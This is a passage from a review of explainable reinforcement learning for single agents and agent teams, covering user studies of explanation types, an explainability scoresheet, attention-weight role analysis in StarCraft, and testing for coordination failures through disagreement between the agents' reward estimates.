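Researchers can also record how long people take, but this varies a lot for unrelated reasons. The choice of measure limits which explanations they can test. If an explanation includes the agent's next action, asking people to predict that action shows only whether they read the explanation.

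In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) measured whether people could identify an agent's goal in Ms. Pacman, a maze game. They trained one agent for each of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as soon as possible. Each of 100 participants saw 16 game situations, four with each type of explanation, and chose the agent's goal from the list. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

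| Explanation | Goals identified | Own understanding, rated 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Statement of its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of the parts of the screen that most influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The statement of the next action comes straight from the agent's policy, so it would pass any match test. Yet people who were given this statement identified the goal at a rate close to guessing, even though they felt they understood the statement almost as well as the video. Only 20.8% of the 48 answers they gave while feeling very confident were right.

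The forecast of rewards worked well for only one goal, losing a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign alone. With the map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. The parts of the screen that people thought mattered for each goal seem to have differed from the parts the network used.

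Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a condition without an explanation, and suggest that a plain statement of the next action can serve as one. By that standard, the map did slightly worse than no explanation. The study involved single agents, but the same test could work for teams if researchers trained several teams on different shared rewards.

### A scoresheet for explanations

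*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) proposes a one-page form for recording what a system can explain. The form covers access to the code and developers, general information about how the system works and how well, and the types of question the system can answer about particular decisions. The "veracity" entry contains a low or high rating of how reliably the explanations reflect the system's real reasons, with space to record what the developers did to ensure this.

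Winikoff and colleagues filled in the form for six systems, including ChatGPT recommending activities for travellers. ChatGPT could answer many types of question, but they found no information about any steps taken to make its answers reflect its actual reasons.

The 2022 method by Boggess and colleagues answers questions about a team. Its answers describe likely paths rather than a particular run, although they look like explanations of one decision. An operator who asks why two robots did not remove an obstacle at 10:40 would not learn of a cause specific to that moment, such as a flat battery, if no predicate covered it.

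The form still lists the veracity of these answers as high, because the software generates them directly from the part of the system that chooses actions. This rating seems too high, since the relevance filter or a gap in the samples can remove the real condition.

Winikoff and colleagues describe an experiment that could reveal such an omission. The tester looks for two situations in which the agents behave differently, even though the explanation for one mentions only features found in both. The flying robot in the earlier example abandons a victim whenever it detects a fire. "It detected the victim" would fail this test as an explanation of a rescue, because the robot also detects the victim when it leaves. The tester does not need access to the network, but does have to find the two situations.

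The form has had little independent testing, since only Winikoff and colleagues had used it when they published it. They deliberately gave it no total score. *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues' report on a 2024 expert seminar, gives a good reason to avoid one: researchers who compete for the highest score may stop trying to learn how their methods work.

### Named roles and learned coordination

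Explanations that use role names, such as "medic" or "scout", are easy to read, but agents may not learn to coordinate in the way those names suggest. Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, measured this gap in StarCraft battles with three types of unit. Strike units attack from a distance, Vanguard units fight at the front, and Support units are medical aircraft.

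The agents' networks use attention, which gives each ally a weight when an agent chooses its action. An agent's weights add up to 1, so in a team with one unit per role, equal attention would be 0.5 for each ally. The table shows the average weights over five training runs.

| Agent | Weight on Strike | Weight on Vanguard | Weight on Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | – | 0.473 | 0.527 |
| Vanguard | 0.565 | – | 0.435 |
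| Support | 0.633 | 0.367 | – |

Hong derived four predictions from the roles and the design of the network, and reports that three held and one ended in a tie. Two of the three that held provide little evidence about whether the roles fit their names. These were that attention would depend on roles at least twice as strongly as in a simpler network without attention, and that removing the role labels would lower the win rate by more than five percentage points. The win rate fell from 79% to 65%, but the version without labels also used one policy for all three roles, which may account for some of the fall.

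The evidence for the predictions about particular roles was weaker. Hong expected Strike to attend mainly to Support, and it did in four of the five runs, but the average margin was small compared with the differences between runs (a standard deviation of 0.072). Hong expected Vanguard to react most to changes in the team's formation, but Support reacted about as strongly. Hong also expected Support to divide its attention more evenly than the others, but its average weights are the least even in the table.

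The comparison with the simpler network is also doubtful. Hong uses the standard deviation of the table's entries to measure how strongly attention depends on roles. This is 0.246, compared with 0.055 for the simpler network. The weights above give 0.246 only if the three empty cells count as zeros, and with those zeros included, even perfectly equal attention would give 0.236. Without the empty cells, the figure is 0.087.

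An earlier analysis of three runs had suggested that Strike attended mainly to Vanguard, but two more runs reversed the result. When Hong removed one component of the network, Strike again attended mainly to Vanguard, by 0.751 to 0.249. Teams with the same role names can therefore learn different patterns, so a sentence such as "Strike watches Support" needs checking for each trained team.

Hong acknowledges that attention weights do not prove what causes an action. To check them, Hong hid the information about one ally at a time and measured how much the agent's policy changed. The changes correlated strongly with the weights within each role (0.976), but less strongly when the comparison included differences in size between roles (0.655).

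A stable role pattern also does not mean the team coordinates well. The pattern persisted in teams of nine, but teams trained at that size won only 11% of their battles.

### When agents' estimates conflict

Some conflicts are not visible in behaviour until the team fails. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for them in the agents' estimates of future reward. Agents that share a reward should give similar estimates for the same situation. If Vᵢ is agent i's estimate for its best action, the total disagreement in state s is

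D(s) = Σ |Vᵢ − Vⱼ|

where the sum covers every pair of agents. If one agent's estimate is 100 and the other's is 20, D is 80. The researchers call a disagreement above a set threshold a Q-value gap. They set the threshold so that about 10% of starting situations exceed it.

Their method, DisQ, calculates D for a possible starting situation and runs the episode only if there is a gap. They combined it with random testing and with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the starting positions that led to the lowest rewards. An episode counted as a failure if its reward was about as low as the worst 5% under random testing. The table shows the percentage of episodes that failed in five of the 16 settings.

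| Task and number of agents | Networks | Random | Random + DisQ | Genetic | Genetic + DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent directs another to a landmark (2) | Separate | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Cover all landmarks (2) | Separate | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| Cover all landmarks (3) | Shared | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Cover all landmarks (6) | Separate | 5.0 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Knight and wizard fight zombies (2) | Separate | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

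In the landmark-directing task, the genetic algorithm with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. But DisQ made both search methods worse in the three-agent task with a shared network. It made no real difference in the zombie game, where the starting positions have little effect on the result.

### Could a healthy summary hide a conflict?

A summary that describes only behaviour can hide such a conflict. The statement "The robots covered both landmarks in 95 of 100 episodes" would be true whether or not the robots' estimates agreed. Gross and colleagues recorded 5,000 episodes of two separately trained agents covering landmarks. A gap between the agents' estimates appeared at some point in 37.6% of the successful episodes, and a summary of results would not distinguish these episodes from the other successes.

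These gaps appeared in 81.8% of failures, but failures were so rare that only about 12% of the episodes with a gap failed. If an operator received an alarm at every gap, about seven in eight alarms would be false.

Agents can also coordinate badly when there is no gap. With separate networks, 18% of the failures in this task never had a gap, and another 59% had one only after the start, too late for DisQ to select them. With a shared network, 74% of the failures never had one. Two robots that meet at a door could both estimate a reward of 100 because each usually gets through first. D would then be zero even though they would collide.

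The gap between the agents' estimates may also explain less than it seems to. In one failure that Gross and colleagues examined, two agents each estimated a total reward of about −40, differing by 4.5, but the actual reward was −83. Both estimates were off by about ten times the gap between them, so the agents' shared optimism may matter more than their disagreement.

A low reward does not prove that coordination failed, since one agent may have acted badly on its own. When the agents had separate networks, they collided in 47.6% of failed episodes and 21.7% of other episodes, so failures often, but not always, involved coordination problems.

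An operator could still use the gap to choose which episodes to inspect, even if the summary looks good. The formula would need to change for large teams, because in a team of 200 agents, a single agent with an unusual estimate appears in only 199 of the 19,900 pairs. Comparing each agent's estimate with the team's median would make that agent easier to find.

The method also needs a separate estimate from each agent for each of its actions, which many training algorithms do not provide. For example, it would not work on the StarCraft teams in Hong's study, because they were trained with MAPPO, which does not produce these estimates.

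### The case for reading the networks

Attention weights and reward estimates come from the agents' networks and do not appear in a log of actions. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should more often explain teams directly from their trained networks. This does not restrict how developers design the agents, and it avoids building a simpler model to imitate them. Such a model takes a lot of computation to train and may miss complex behaviour. Winikoff and colleagues also warn that explanations from a substitute model may not match the real system's reasons.

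Internal methods could separate causes that always occur together in the record, such as the crowd and the glass door, which were both present in all 100 runs of the delivery robots. Measuring which inputs most affect the network's choice could point to the door without waiting for a day with no crowd. Researchers could then copy the internal activity from a run with the door open into a run with it closed, a technique called activation patching. If the robot tried to enter, they would know that this activity affects its decision.

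Poupart and colleagues suggest several uses for teams:

- Decoding messages that agents have learned to send one another. A log contains the signals but not their meaning, and altering a message inside the receiving agent's network could show what it changes.
- Grouping agents with similar roles by comparing their internal activity.
- Estimating contributions more cheaply than with Shapley values.
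- Steering a swarm by adjusting its agents' internal activity, for example to make them more cooperative or divide goals among them. Researchers have already used this technique to make an agent favour different goals.

They describe these directions as speculative. Most of the multi-agent work they review concerns contribution scores, differences between policies, simpler models extracted from networks, or networks designed to predict concepts that people know, so it provides little evidence about reading the internal activity of ordinary trained teams. The studies by Hong (teams of up to nine agents) and by Gross and colleagues (up to six) add some evidence, but their results are mixed.

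Poupart and colleagues also acknowledge that internal methods can produce findings that look meaningful but are not, and that the methods' measures often have limited predictive power. The results can't be checked against a network's true reasons because no one has a list of those reasons.

Even a correct finding would need translating for an operator. The map in the Ms. Pacman study came directly from the agent's network, and people misread it for every goal. "Support gives Strike a weight of 0.633" is also hard to use. Translating it as "the medic follows the marine" makes it easier, but adds a claim about movement that the weight does not contain.

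The translated sentence therefore needs its own tests. Researchers could check in the recordings whether the medic moves after the marine does, then place the marine somewhere new and see whether the medic follows. If the medic stays put when the marine moves, the sentence is false, even if the weight is correct. Researchers could also ask operators to choose a safe route for the medic, with and without the sentence.
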